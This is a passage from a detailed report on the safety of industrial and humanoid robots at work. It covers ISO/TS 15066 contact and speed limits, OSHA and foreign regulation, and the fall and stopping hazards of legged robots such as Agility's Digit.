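- **With a 22.7 kg (50-pound) load:** m_R = 52.7 kg and μ = 52.7 × 40/92.7 ≈ 22.7 kg, so v = 280/√(22.7 × 25,000) ≈ 0.37 m/s

(In the second case, μ matches the payload only by coincidence.)

The load lowers the permitted speed by 13%. This safety calculation uses the payload directly but does not use the NIOSH lifting limit. It also has no threshold at 50 pounds, and a 100-pound load would lower the speed only a little further, to 0.35 m/s.

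The effect of payload also depends on which part of the body the robot hits. A hand that is free to move is so light that the robot pushes it aside, and the permitted speed is about 1.3 m/s with or without the load.

Clamping is more dangerous. Zanella and colleagues criticize the standard for using the lower force limit in this case but keeping a formula in which the body part can still recoil. A trapped body part can't, so they treat m_H as infinite, which makes μ equal to m_R. For the loaded arm, the two methods give very different speeds:

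| Clamped body part | Standard's formula (m/s) | Formula for a body part that can't move (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Hand | 0.66 | 0.07 |

An integrator who relied on the standard's formula could let the robot approach a trapped hand more than nine times too fast. Measuring the finished installation should reveal the error, because DGUV's method requires the measuring device to be fixed in place so it can't recoil.

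### Keeping the robot away from people

At 0.37 m/s, an arm takes 5.4 seconds to move a box 2 meters. Stretch's advertised rate of 800 cases an hour allows 4.5 seconds for each case, including the time to grip it and return for the next. DGUV also considers large, angular and heavy objects unsuitable for robots that rely on contact limits. Preventing contact will often be more practical for a robot that carries 50-pound boxes.

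One method, called speed and separation monitoring, uses sensors to track people and slows or stops the robot before anyone can reach it. The standard adds up six distances to find the smallest safe gap:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped.
- S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- S_s is how far it moves while braking.
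- C is how far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect them.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* rewrites the first three terms using the speeds of the robot (v_r) and the person (v_h):

(v_r + v_h) × reaction time + (v_r/2 + v_h) × stopping time

The second part uses half the robot's speed because the robot slows steadily to zero during braking. Suppose a robot moves at 1.5 m/s toward a person walking at 1.6 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and needs another 0.5 seconds to stop. The first three terms come to 1.8 m. With 0.3 m for the other terms, the robot must begin reacting when the person is 2.1 m away. If a heavy load lengthens the stopping time to 0.7 seconds, the required distance grows to about 2.6 m.

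A slower robot needs a smaller gap. At 0.5 m/s, with a stopping time of 0.2 seconds, the same robot needs only 1.1 m. Many systems therefore slow the robot as someone approaches instead of stopping it at once, which avoids stops when people are only passing by.

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that engineers have to use worst-case reaction times in the calculation, including the effects of slow software and hardware faults. A camera system that usually spots a person in 50 milliseconds but sometimes takes 400 has to be treated as taking 400 milliseconds. The robot's tool and anything it carries also take up space, as *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* notes, so a long box brings the danger closer to people than the gripper alone would.

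Engineers can combine this method with contact limits. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes earlier systems that let the robot work fast when people are far away and apply the contact limits only when someone is close. This avoids the main drawback of using contact limits alone, which is that the robot has to move slowly even when nobody is near.

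### Objections to the contact limits

Some researchers object that pain is the wrong measure, since brief pain does no lasting harm. Behrens and colleagues expect limits based on pain to make robots slow, and ask whether the lost productivity is justified. Early studies suggest that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force that first causes pain.

Zanella and colleagues reply that limits based on pain give a safety margin that injury data cannot yet provide. Most injury data come from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which give little information about mild injuries in living people.

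The standard's limits seem to fall between pain and injury. If bruising starts at three times the pain threshold, the proposed chest limit of 110 N implies bruising at around 330 N, somewhat above the 280 N that the standard allows. Han and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, likewise found that pain began below the standard's limits and reached the most people could bear only above them. Very few of the subjects who reached that level had even minor bruises. The limits are reasonable for rare accidents, but employers should not tell workers that contact within them is painless.

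Sharp objects are a more serious problem for force limits. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked whether a weak, force-limited robot is acceptable if it handles a knife. The pressure limits are intended for such cases. If the corner of a carton touches someone's breastbone over 0.75 cm², the limit of 240 N/cm² for a brief impact there allows at most 180 N, even if the corner spreads the force evenly. The loaded arm in the earlier example would have to slow from 0.37 to 0.24 m/s.

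Rounding a robot's own edges doesn't protect people from the corners of an object it carries. DGUV suggests turning edges away from people as the robot moves, but a robot that unloads mixed cartons from a trailer may not be able to identify their edges in advance. Its integrator would have to design for the most dangerous corner it might carry or keep people out of reach.

Critics also disagree about the robot's effective mass. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call the standard's speed limits "severely conservative" because it often overestimates this mass, which varies with the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues calculated the mass throughout the workspace of a Franka Emika Panda, a small collaborative arm. On average, the standard's estimate reduced the permitted speed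 for chest contact to 57% of the speed based on the calculated mass. But they warn that the standard can underestimate the mass in some postures, which would make the permitted speed too high.

Halving the mass of the moving parts makes less sense for a walking robot, because its whole body moves toward the person. For a robot as heavy as Digit 5 (129 kg) carrying a 22.7 kg tote, counting the robot's full mass instead of half lowers the speed limit for a brief chest impact only from 0.34 to 0.31 m/s. If the robot pins the person against a wall, the limit falls from 0.09 to 0.07 m/s. These figures assume the robot stays upright, and a fall would need a different calculation.

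The formula also uses the relative speed of the robot and the person, so a collision can exceed the limit for the chest when someone walks at 1.4 m/s into a stationary robot of this size. A speed limit on the robot cannot prevent such a collision, but padding and rounded surfaces can soften it.

The collision model also doesn't cover long contact, such as when a person and a robot carry something together. Zanella and colleagues note that steady or repeated loading could strain muscles and joints even if no single push is too hard. A robot like ergoCub, which helps a person lift, would need a separate assessment of that risk.

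The head needs the strictest limits. Even the small Franka arm with nothing attached is limited to 0.15 m/s for a brief contact with the face, based on the standard's estimate of its mass. Zanella and colleagues put the limit at 0.10 m/s if the head can't move. DGUV advises integrators to arrange the workplace so that the robot can't reach anyone's head, and says that it must never touch the eyes or larynx. Keeping a robot away from people's heads is easier when it is an arm bolted to a table than when it moves around a warehouse where people bend down to pick things up. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft on contact limits for machines in general, covers the body only up to the shoulders.

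Researchers know little about safe contact with the neck. Doctors advising Behrens and colleagues ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow near important nerves could have unpredictable effects, so the proposed limits for that muscle are estimates based on the temple.

The limits may also protect some workers less than others. The subjects in Mainz were healthy, and DGUV warns that the results don't readily apply to people who are ill. Men and metalworkers had higher pain thresholds than the other subjects, while age made little difference. Behrens and colleagues partly address this with a statistical model that estimates limits for any mix of men and women. For a blunt impact on the breastbone, the model's coefficients give limits of about 133 N for an all-male workforce and 77 N for an all-female one.

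Both of those limits use the standard's third quartile, so most people would still feel pain at them. The limit would have to be about 40 N to spare 75% of women any pain, which is closer to what NIOSH aimed for with lifting. The arm with the 50-pound load could then move at only about 0.05 m/s, too slowly for almost any job. That estimate is based on tests of ten women and ten men, so the exact speed is uncertain.

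## Which bodies and laws govern robots at work

No US regulation contains the contact limits in ISO 10218, or any other limit written specifically for robots. OSHA issued guidelines on robot safety in 1987 and now covers robots in a chapter of its technical manual for inspectors, but neither creates duties for employers. Inspectors instead apply OSHA's general machinery rules, some of which are more than 50 years old. Some governments in Europe and Asia go further and regulate robots before they can be sold, and one specifies the height of the fence around a robot.

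### The OSHA rules that apply to robots

OSHA's machine-guarding rule requires employers to protect workers from hazards such as moving parts, pinch points and flying chips. It does not prescribe a method, so a fence, a light curtain or a scanner that stops the robot can satisfy it.

The guarding rule may not cover every way a robot could hurt someone. In 2009, a lathe at Loren Cook, a Missouri fan maker, threw a 12-pound piece of metal that killed the operator. OSHA cited the company for lacking a suitable guard. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the rule covers hazards of routine operation, not the ejection of a large object during a serious malfunction. The ruling is binding only in seven central states, but an employer anywhere could use it as a defense after a robot threw a box that hit someone.

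The lockout/tagout rule covers repairs, cleaning and clearing jams. Workers have to shut the machine down, disconnect its energy sources, put a lock on each disconnect, release any stored energy and check that the machine can't start. In a robot, stored energy includes compressed air, charged capacitors and a raised arm that could drop. OSHA doesn't accept push buttons and other control circuits as a way of disconnecting energy, so pressing the emergency stop is not enough. The rule exempts minor adjustments during normal production if they are routine, repetitive and integral to the work, but the employer must still protect the worker by another effective means.

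Technicians sometimes need the power on to diagnose a fault. For that work, OSHA recommends putting the robot in manual mode, which limits it to 250 mm per second (10 inches per second). The technician holds a switch in its middle position, and the robot stops if they let go or squeeze too hard. The speed limit is supposed to give people time to get out of the way. The limit is about twice the maximum speed at which the loaded arm in the earlier example could press on a trapped person's chest without exceeding the contact limit.

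OSHA also has a rule on powered industrial trucks, such as forklifts, that covers their design and maintenance and requires employers to train and evaluate drivers. OSHA doesn't list this rule on its robotics page or among the standards in the robot chapter of its manual, and the manual distinguishes mobile robots from industrial trucks because the robots have no driver. But the rule covers "specialized industrial trucks" with electric motors and doesn't exempt driverless ones, so it probably applies to a forklift that drives itself, at least for maintenance and design. It is less clear whether the rule applies to a small cart that carries totes.

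The electrical rules cover wiring, shock hazards and work on live parts. They also require employers to use "approved" equipment, which usually means an outside laboratory has tested it.

The technical manual gives inspectors a checklist for robots. They should obtain the risk assessment, a written analysis of each task and its hazards, and check whether the employer has updated it as the work has changed. They should also check that the guards work and that nobody has disabled them. Training should include people who only pass through the area, such as cleaners and warehouse staff. An employer can detect altered safety settings by comparing checksums, short codes that the software calculates from the settings and that change when the settings do.

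These duties fall on employers. OSHA can't order a robot maker to redesign or recall a product, but it can cite a maker or integrator for safety violations that affect that company's own staff. At a site with several employers, it can also cite a company that creates a hazard for another company's workers. If an Agility technician disabled a safeguard at a GXO warehouse, for example, OSHA could in principle cite both companies. An employer that installs a robot itself also takes on the integrator's responsibilities.

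### A citation after a death in Alabama

In June 2016, a sensor fault stopped a production line at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker, entered the robot's enclosure with three colleagues to clear the fault. Nobody had locked out the power. The robot restarted and crushed Elsea, who died of her injuries.

That December, OSHA cited Ajin and two staffing agencies for 23 violations and proposed fines of about $2.57 million, without needing a robot standard to do so. It cited Ajin over lockout and machine guarding, and the agencies for failing to provide locks.

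To prove that an employer broke a specific rule such as lockout, OSHA has to show four things:

1. **The rule applied.** Clearing a fault inside the enclosure was servicing work, and the robot could start unexpectedly.
2. **The employer did not follow it.** The workers went in without locking out the power.
3. **Workers had access to the hazard.** Four people were inside the enclosure.
4. **The employer knew about the violation, or could have known with reasonable care.** A supervisor's knowledge usually counts as the company's.

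OSHA would have had to prove more in a general duty case, including that a practical fix existed.

The proposed fine was large because OSHA classed 19 of the violations as willful and counted each instance separately. At the maximum then in force, $124,709 per violation, those 19 would come to about $2.37 million.

In 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty to the federal crime of willfully violating the lockout rule and causing a death. The court imposed the maximum fine of $500,000, ordered the company to pay $1 million to Elsea's estate, and put it on probation for three years with an outside safety auditor. OSHA did not cite the robot's maker or the integrator.

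### State plans

Twenty-one states and Puerto Rico enforce their own workplace safety rules for most private employers. Several other states run plans that cover only state and local government workers. Federal OSHA approves each plan, pays up to half of its costs and monitors the results.

Two of the Digit robot's best-known sites have different regulators. Federal OSHA covers the GXO warehouse in Georgia, while South Carolina's own agency covers the Schaeffler factory. A company that uses the same robot at several sites should check the local rules, because one safety review may not be enough.

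California's farm safety rules required an operator at the controls of a moving tractor, which ruled out driverless tractors. Federal OSHA has no equivalent requirement. In 2022 the state's standards board rejected a petition from the manufacturer Monarch Tractor to change the California requirement.

### What an "OSHA-recognized" laboratory does

OSHA recognizes private laboratories, such as UL and Intertek, as competent to test and certify products, but it does not itself approve robots or any other product. These nationally recognized testing laboratories (NRTLs) must be independent of the companies whose products they test, and OSHA recognizes each one only for particular test standards.

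An employer can usually show that electrical equipment is "approved" by pointing to an NRTL's mark. OSHA also accepts custom-made equipment if the manufacturer declares it safe based on test data that the employer keeps for inspectors.

A laboratory can certify a whole model by testing samples and then visiting the factory regularly to check that production units still match them. The maker can put the laboratory's mark on every unit. In a field evaluation, an engineer examines equipment where the customer has installed it, and the result applies only to that equipment. This suits custom machines and machines made in small numbers. If the customer later modifies the equipment, it may need another evaluation.

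In *Beyond the Hype*, which its news list *The Latest From Agility* dates to November 24, 2025, Agility Robotics announced that its robot Digit had passed NRTL field testing at an e-commerce customer's fulfillment site. Elsewhere the company describes the result as "approval" on a customer's commercial production line and says that the on-site checks covered mechanical, shock and interaction hazards.

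In its headline, Agility called this an "OSHA-recognized safety field inspection", which a buyer could easily misread. OSHA recognizes the laboratory but not the results of its individual inspections, and OSHA did not inspect or endorse Digit.

The inspection is still better evidence than a maker's own assurance, because an independent laboratory examined a humanoid in a real workplace and found it acceptable. But Agility's account doesn't name the laboratory or the standard it tested against, so it's hard to tell what "interaction hazards" included, or whether the laboratory considered people walking beside the robot without a barrier.

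The result also does not show that Digit is safe at other sites, where the floor, the loads and the people nearby may differ. It does not apply to Digit 5, a heavier robot that Agility unveiled ten months later. It also does not show whether the customer has met its own duties as an employer, such as training workers and locking out power during repairs.

Agility also says it built Digit to comply with standards including ISO 10218 and R15.08. A robot can comply with a standard without a laboratory having certified it.

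### Standards for arms, mobile robots and driverless trucks

ISO spent nearly eight years revising ISO 10218, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The new edition states more precisely how reliable each safety function must be. It also incorporates three separate documents on collaborative robots, grippers and stations where people load parts by hand. It adds cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could make a robot dangerous.

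Part 1, on the robot itself, now sorts robots into two classes, with lighter requirements for the less dangerous one. A Class I robot has a moving mass of no more than 10 kg, pushes with no more than 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 mm per second. A force of 50 newtons can hold up about 5 kg, so any robot that can lift 50 pounds is in Class II, even if it is padded.

ISO 10218 applies to industrial robots, not to surgical, military or household ones. It can cover an arm on a mobile base but not the hazards of the base driving around. ISO is drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance.

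The American version is R15.06. The Robotic Industries Association, which published the 2012 edition, has since become part of the Association for Advancing Automation (A3). The new ISO edition came out in 2025, and A3 published R15.06-2025 later that year. OSHA's technical manual still cites the 2012 edition but recommends using current standards. Canada's version is Z434.

OSHA describes R15.06 as forward-looking, meaning it mainly concerns new installations, so a new edition doesn't automatically make existing robots unacceptable. OSHA refers employers with older robots to a separate technical report, but an employer that rebuilds an old robot should check it against the current edition.

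R15.08 is A3's standard for industrial mobile robots. Part 1, from 2020, is for makers, and Part 2, from 2023, is for integrators. It divides the machines into three types:

- **Type A:** a mobile base with nothing attached.
- **Type B:** a mobile base with an attachment other than an arm, such as a short conveyor.
- **Type C:** a mobile base with an arm. Stretch fits this description.

ISO 3691-4, whose latest edition is from 2023, covers driverless industrial trucks, including automated forklifts and many of the carts that carry goods around warehouses. It includes requirements for brakes, for sensors that detect people and for the layout of the site. A truck's route should normally have at least half a meter of clearance on both sides so that the truck can't crush someone against a wall or rack. Where the aisle is too narrow, the site needs other precautions, such as a much lower speed.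 Compliance therefore depends on the site as well as the truck, and the same machine could meet the standard in one warehouse but fail it in another with narrower aisles.

The two mobile standards overlap because a cart that steers around obstacles can count as both a driverless truck and a mobile robot. An integrator may have to apply both, and R15.06 as well if the cart carries an arm.

### How a voluntary standard becomes evidence

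For two years after the 1970 Act took effect, Congress let OSHA adopt existing consensus standards as law without the usual public comment process. Many of OSHA's older rules date from this period, and the truck rule still refers to a 1969 design standard. The first edition of R15.06 came out in 1986, after this period had ended, so OSHA would have to go through full rulemaking to make it binding, as it did with ergonomics.

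OSHA therefore can't cite an employer simply for breaking R15.06. But a consensus standard can serve as evidence, both in general duty cases and when a binding rule is vague. For example, the guarding rule doesn't say how far a light curtain should be from a robot, but an expert can testify that an ordinary integrator would calculate the distance from the robot's stopping time, as the standard requires. An employer whose curtain was much closer than that would have difficulty arguing that the guard was adequate.

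Employers can also use consensus standards in their defense. If an employer departs from an OSHA rule but follows a newer consensus standard that protects workers at least as well, OSHA normally treats the departure as too minor for a citation.

In most cases, workers' compensation pays an injured employee regardless of fault but bars the employee from suing the employer. The employee can still sue the robot's maker or integrator. The employee's lawyer would look for requirements that the defendant failed to meet, and the defendant would present its compliance as evidence of reasonable care.

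Suppose a robot crushes a worker's hand, and later measurements show it exceeded the contact limit. A lawyer would ask for the integrator's risk assessment and original force measurements. If the integrator never measured the force on a hand, the standard is strong evidence against it. If it did measure the force, but the employer later fitted a heavier gripper without repeating the test, the integrator has a much better defense. Companies should keep these records for as long as they use or support the robot.

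Complying with a standard does not guarantee that a company will win a lawsuit. US courts have long held that an entire industry can be careless. In a 1932 case about coal barges that sank in a storm, a court found the tugboats towing them unfit for lack of working radios, even though few tugs carried radios. The absence of a standard doesn't protect a company either. In 1983, three years before the first edition of R15.06, a jury awarded $10 million to the family of Robert Williams, the car-plant worker whom a robot killed in 1979.

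A contract gives a standard more direct force. If an integrator promises to deliver an installation that complies with R15.06 and doesn't, the customer can refuse to accept it or sue for breach of contract, even if nobody has been injured.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law regulates the machine before anyone uses it. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027, applies directly in every EU country. Makers must assess the risks, meet health and safety requirements, document how they did so, and put the CE mark on the machine. National authorities can order unsafe machines off the market, a power that OSHA lacks.

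A robot arm sold on its own usually counts as partly completed machinery, because it can't do a job until someone adds a gripper and safeguards. The integrator that completes the installation takes on the manufacturer's duties for the whole system. A humanoid that arrives ready to work is more likely to count as a complete machine, which would put those duties on its maker.

Users can also legally become manufacturers. If an employer changes a machine's hardware or software in a way the maker did not foresee, and the change creates a new hazard or a greater risk that calls for new protective measures, the employer must assess the machine again.

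The regulation has new requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a term that it connects with machine learning:

- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Its maker must enable recording of data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Where relevant, the machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand.

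An independent body must assess any machine-learning system with self-evolving behavior that performs a safety function. A robot that relies on such a system to decide when to stop for a person would need this assessment, but learning better ways to grip cartons would not by itself require it. The regulation is less clear about a model that the maker trains once and then freezes, since the robot's behavior no longer evolves after the sale. Many robots are likely to use frozen models, so how the regulation is interpreted could determine how many need independent assessment.

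Makers must also consider the psychological stress of working with a machine. A robot could stay within every contact limit and still fail this requirement if it repeatedly rushed toward people and stopped just short of them.

Under the regulation, once the European Commission lists a consensus standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a machine that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Makers can use another method, but they then have to show that it meets those requirements.

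The EU's AI Act overlapped with the Machinery Regulation because it treated some machine-learning safety components as high-risk AI. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 largely exempts machinery from the Act's direct requirements and lets the Commission add rules on AI to the Machinery Regulation. Robot makers should therefore have one main set of safety requirements, though they won't know all of it until the Commission acts. The AI Act still covers AI that manages people. For example, software that assigns tasks to warehouse workers based on their individual behavior is high-risk, with duties due to start in December 2027.

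The EU's new product liability rules apply to products that go on sale from December 9, 2026. They treat software as a product. If a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred, a court must presume the product is defective, though the maker can try to rebut this. An injured person who proves a breach of the Machinery Regulation would therefore have a stronger position than an American who proves a breach of R15.06.

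### The UK, Japan, South Korea and China

Britain spreads the duties more widely than the United States. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and anyone else the work might endanger, as far as is reasonably practicable. It also requires designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers to make equipment safe for use at work, so HSE can prosecute a robot maker directly.

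More detailed British rules require employers to choose suitable equipment, maintain it and keep people away from dangerous parts, using fixed guards as the first choice. Separate 2008 regulations cover the design of new machinery and are based on the EU directive that is about to expire. Britain accepts the CE mark, and Northern Ireland will follow the new EU regulation.

Japan has binding rules specifically for industrial robots. Employers must put up a fence or take other measures where a moving robot could endanger workers, and they must give special training to anyone who programs or repairs one. A machine doesn't count as an industrial robot under these rules if all its drive motors are rated at 80 watts or less.

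The threshold concerns power, which is not the same as payload. In principle, 80 watts could raise a 50-pound tote at 0.36 meters per second:

80/(22.7 × 9.81) ≈ 0.36 m/s

A slow robot could therefore lift a heavy load and remain exempt. For years, the rule encouraged makers to use small motors in robots that work near people. In 2013 Japan's labor ministry clarified that more powerful robots can work without a fence if a risk assessment shows that they don't endanger workers, or if the maker and integrator follow ISO 10218.

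South Korea requires a fence at least 1.8 m high around robots that could injure workers. Where a conveyor or other equipment leaves no room for one, the employer must install a pressure-sensitive mat, light curtain or similar device. The labor ministry can waive these requirements for a robot that meets Korean or international safety standards, so meeting a voluntary standard has much more practical value there than in the United States. Makers and importers must declare that industrial robots meet safety requirements. Employers must have the robots inspected within three years of installation and every two years after that.

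China's Work Safety Law makes employers responsible for safe equipment and for training the people who use it. China also adopted both parts of ISO 10218 as national standards, numbered GB 11291. The "GB" prefix marks them as mandatory. The Chinese version of the contact limits, GB/T 36008, is only recommended, as the "GB/T" prefix indicates. Both parts of GB 11291 are based on editions of ISO 10218 that ISO has since replaced.

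In early 2026, a technical committee under China's industry ministry published a framework for standards on humanoid robots and AI that controls a physical body. One of its six parts covers safety and ethics. The framework outlines the standards China intends to write but does not itself set limits for robots.

### San Mateo County's robot permits

In August 2026, the supervisors of San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, told staff to draft rules for robots in workplaces. KQED reported that the county could become the first to make companies pay for a permit before bringing in humanoid robots.

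The supervisors approved the ordinance 4–0 in a first vote on September 15. Supervisor Ray Mueller introduced it, according to The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026). It would cover robots that meet all of these conditions:

- They use cameras or sensors.
- They operate at least partly without human control.
- They work where employees or the public can go.
- They run on rechargeable lithium-ion batteries.

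The definition would include a humanoid in an open warehouse and probably a cleaning robot in a shop. An arm that plugs into the wall would be exempt, however much it could lift. The battery condition reflects the county's concern about battery fires, which can reignite. Part of the permit fee would pay for inspections, special equipment and training for firefighters and other emergency workers.

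San Mateo County's ordinance would require permit applicants to name the manufacturer and disclose the robot's safety record and any recalls, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *San Mateo County Advances Worker Protections for Autonomous Robots* (2026). Applicants would also have to show that they comply with rules on batteries, accessibility, privacy and food safety. If the county published its permits, the ordinance could give injury researchers a public list of workplaces that use robots, which they now lack.

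The ordinance also addresses job losses, which no OSHA rule does. A business would have to assess the robot's economic impact and choose one of three remedies for displaced workers: another job at equal or better pay, 60 days' notice plus severance, or a fee paid into a county retraining fund.

The rules would apply only in unincorporated areas, the parts of the county outside any city, so they would not cover many of the county's employers. San Francisco International Airport is in the unincorporated area, but the city of San Francisco owns it, so the county might have trouble enforcing permits there.

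The ordinance needs a second vote and would take effect 30 days after final adoption. That vote was still pending on September 18, according to TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026). There appears to be no later report of a final vote, so employers should check with the county before assuming they need a permit.

### Who has to follow each rule

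| Body | Instrument | Legal force | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA | Guarding, lockout, truck and electrical rules; general duty clause | Binding | Employer |
| OSHA | Technical manual | Guidance for inspectors | Nobody directly |
| State plan agencies | State safety rules | Binding in that state | Employer |
| NRTLs | Certification or field evaluation | Usual way to meet OSHA's electrical approval rule | Employer, who must use approved equipment |
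| ISO and A3 | ISO 10218 and R15.06 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them | Maker (Part 1), integrator (Part 2) |
| A3 | R15.08 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Maker (Part 1), integrator (Part 2) |
| ISO | ISO 3691-4 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Maker and integrator |
| European Union | Machinery Regulation | Binding from January 20, 2027 | Maker and integrator; employer who substantially modifies a machine |
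| United Kingdom | Health and Safety at Work Act and machinery regulations | Binding | Maker, integrator and employer |
| Japan | Industrial robot rules | Binding | Employer |
| South Korea | Fencing and inspection rules | Binding | Employer |
| South Korea | Safety declaration | Binding | Maker or importer |
| China | Work Safety Law | Binding | Employer |
| China | GB 11291 | Issued as mandatory | Maker (Part 1), integrator (Part 2) |
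| San Mateo County | Robot permit ordinance | Final adoption pending in September 2026 | Employer or other business using the robot |

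## Where the rules fail to cover autonomous machines

Most rules on industrial robots were written for an arm bolted to the floor, repeating one job inside a fence. Cutting its power made it safe, and an assessment of the job stayed valid until someone changed the job. Neither is true of a two-legged robot that walks around a warehouse, switches between jobs and regularly receives new software.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

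An emergency stop either cuts power to the motors immediately (category 0) or uses the motors to bring the machine to rest and then cuts power (category 1). Both leave the machine without power, which works for a robot arm because brakes lock its joints, but a standing humanoid would fall. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, the technology chief of the robot-safety company FORT Robotics, warns that the fall could be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

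Digit 5 weighs 129 kg. If its center of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, about half its height, its energy relative to the floor is:

129 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 1,140 joules, or 1.1 kJ

A fall would release slightly less energy, because a fallen robot's center of mass is still above the floor. A 22.7 kg tote held at 1.1 m would add about 245 joules.

The contact limits are tiny in comparison. When a robot hits someone's chest with the 280 N that ISO allows for a brief impact, the flesh stores only:

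280²/(2 × 25,000) ≈ 1.6 joules

The robot's fall has about 700 times the energy that corresponds to the chest limit. Most of that energy might go into the floor, especially if the robot folded at the knees or struck the person a glancing blow. But even 1% of it would be seven times the energy that corresponds to the limit.

A person would also have little time to get away. If the robot toppled like a rigid pole from a lean of 5 degrees, it would hit the floor in about 1.3 seconds, with its head moving at about 7 m/s. That is enough time for someone watching to step aside, but probably not for someone with their back turned.

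Early versions of Digit fell for this kind of reason, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot could fall if it had a problem communicating with the controller. Later versions have the controller on board and make a category 1 stop if communication fails.

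For a balancing robot, a category 1 stop is safe only if it ends in a posture that the robot can hold without power, such as sitting or kneeling. The robot also needs working motors, battery and balance software until it reaches that posture. A power failure stops an ordinary machine, but it can make a humanoid fall, and a controlled stop can't prevent this because it needs power too. Aircraft makers deal with a similar problem by duplicating critical parts, but duplicate motors and batteries would make a robot heavier and more expensive.

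Bivans would rather have robots avoid emergency stops by slowing down or changing route early. A robot would continuously calculate how much space it needs from its speed, the friction of the floor and the height of its center of mass. This makes sense as a first line of defense. Bivans also suggests that a robot could wirelessly warn people through their wearable devices "milliseconds before an instability occurs". That is less convincing, because people need about a fifth of a second to start reacting, and Agility's experience shows the risk of making a safety system depend on a communication link.

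### How Digit 5 behaves near people

Until Digit 5, Agility kept every deployed Digit behind barriers because the robots might fall. Diez told Claims Journal that a customer can't put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If those dimensions are in feet, 150 enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet.

Agility's alternative is "cooperative safety", which Melonee Wise, then the company's chief product officer, explained at a 2025 trade show. In cooperative work, a person and a robot can be in the same place but don't touch the same things, whereas in collaborative work they can touch the same object at the same time. Wise said there were then "zero" cooperatively safe humanoids (Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025)). Digit 5 is therefore meant to work near people without handing them boxes.

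Digit 5 uses sensors and AI to detect people, and it can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the robot dropping to its knees when a person comes around a corner. Kneeling would cut the energy of a fall by 44% if it lowered the center of mass from 0.9 m to 0.5 m, and it makes the robot less likely to topple if it loses power.

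But kneeling takes time. Suppose a robot needs two seconds to stop and kneel. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time. If the robot is about 1.8 m tall and could fall while kneeling, the person needs to stay another 1.8 m away. The robot would therefore have to react when the person is about 5 m away, which is impossible if the person steps out from behind a rack 2 m away. Employers could reduce this risk by slowing robots near blind corners or installing cameras that cover the area around the corner.

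Frequent kneeling could also reduce a robot's working time. If people passed the robot 30 times an hour and each interruption took 20 seconds, it would lose 10 minutes of every hour. An employer might then be tempted to shorten the detection distance or put the barrier back.

Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar wheeled robots, even with these features. An employer who needs a robot only for flat floors could avoid much of the problem by choosing a wheeled one.

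### Places and tasks that change

An integrator usually assesses a robot arm in one place, doing a known list of tasks, so they can work out where a light curtain should go or which body parts the arm could trap. A humanoid might unload pallets in the morning and feed a machine in the afternoon. Six jobs, five work areas and four kinds of container give up to 120 combinations to assess, not counting differences in who else might be walking past.

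Existing standards also divide up robots in a way that leaves humanoids out. MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice from a British manufacturing trade association, summarizes the case for a new standard:

- ISO 3691-4, on driverless trucks, excludes robots that have to balance.
- ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around.
- ISO 13482, on service robots, doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

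A working draft from ISO on other industrial mobile robots excludes balancing robots too, leaving them to a separate standard.

Applying the standards for arms and mobile robots together would not fully cover humanoids. Wise pointed out that mobile robots stay safe mainly by avoiding all contact, whereas a humanoid is useful only because it picks things up. Its software has to distinguish a box it should grasp from a person it must not touch, even when the person is holding the box.

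One solution is to approve a set of operating conditions instead of a list of jobs. An integrator might approve a robot for loads up to 23 kg, dry and level floors, speeds up to 1 m/s and aisles at least 2 m wide. The robot could then do any job within those limits but would have to reject any job outside them. Developers of driverless cars already use this approach, limiting cars to certain roads and weather.

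Bivans proposes a site-wide controller that decides whether a robot may enter an area, based on how many people are there and how urgent the task is. If the area became crowded, the robot would slow down. Both ideas require the robot or the site to measure the relevant conditions. Counting people is feasible, but a robot may not detect a patch of oil until it slips.

### Software that changes after the assessment

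A traditional robot arm follows a program that an engineer can read. Many newer robots are controlled by software that learns to move through practice, mostly in simulation. Agility trains Digit this way, and the chipmaker NVIDIA says simulation has cut the time Agility needs to develop and test a new controller from weeks to days. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Figure sends new capabilities to its deployed robots every week.

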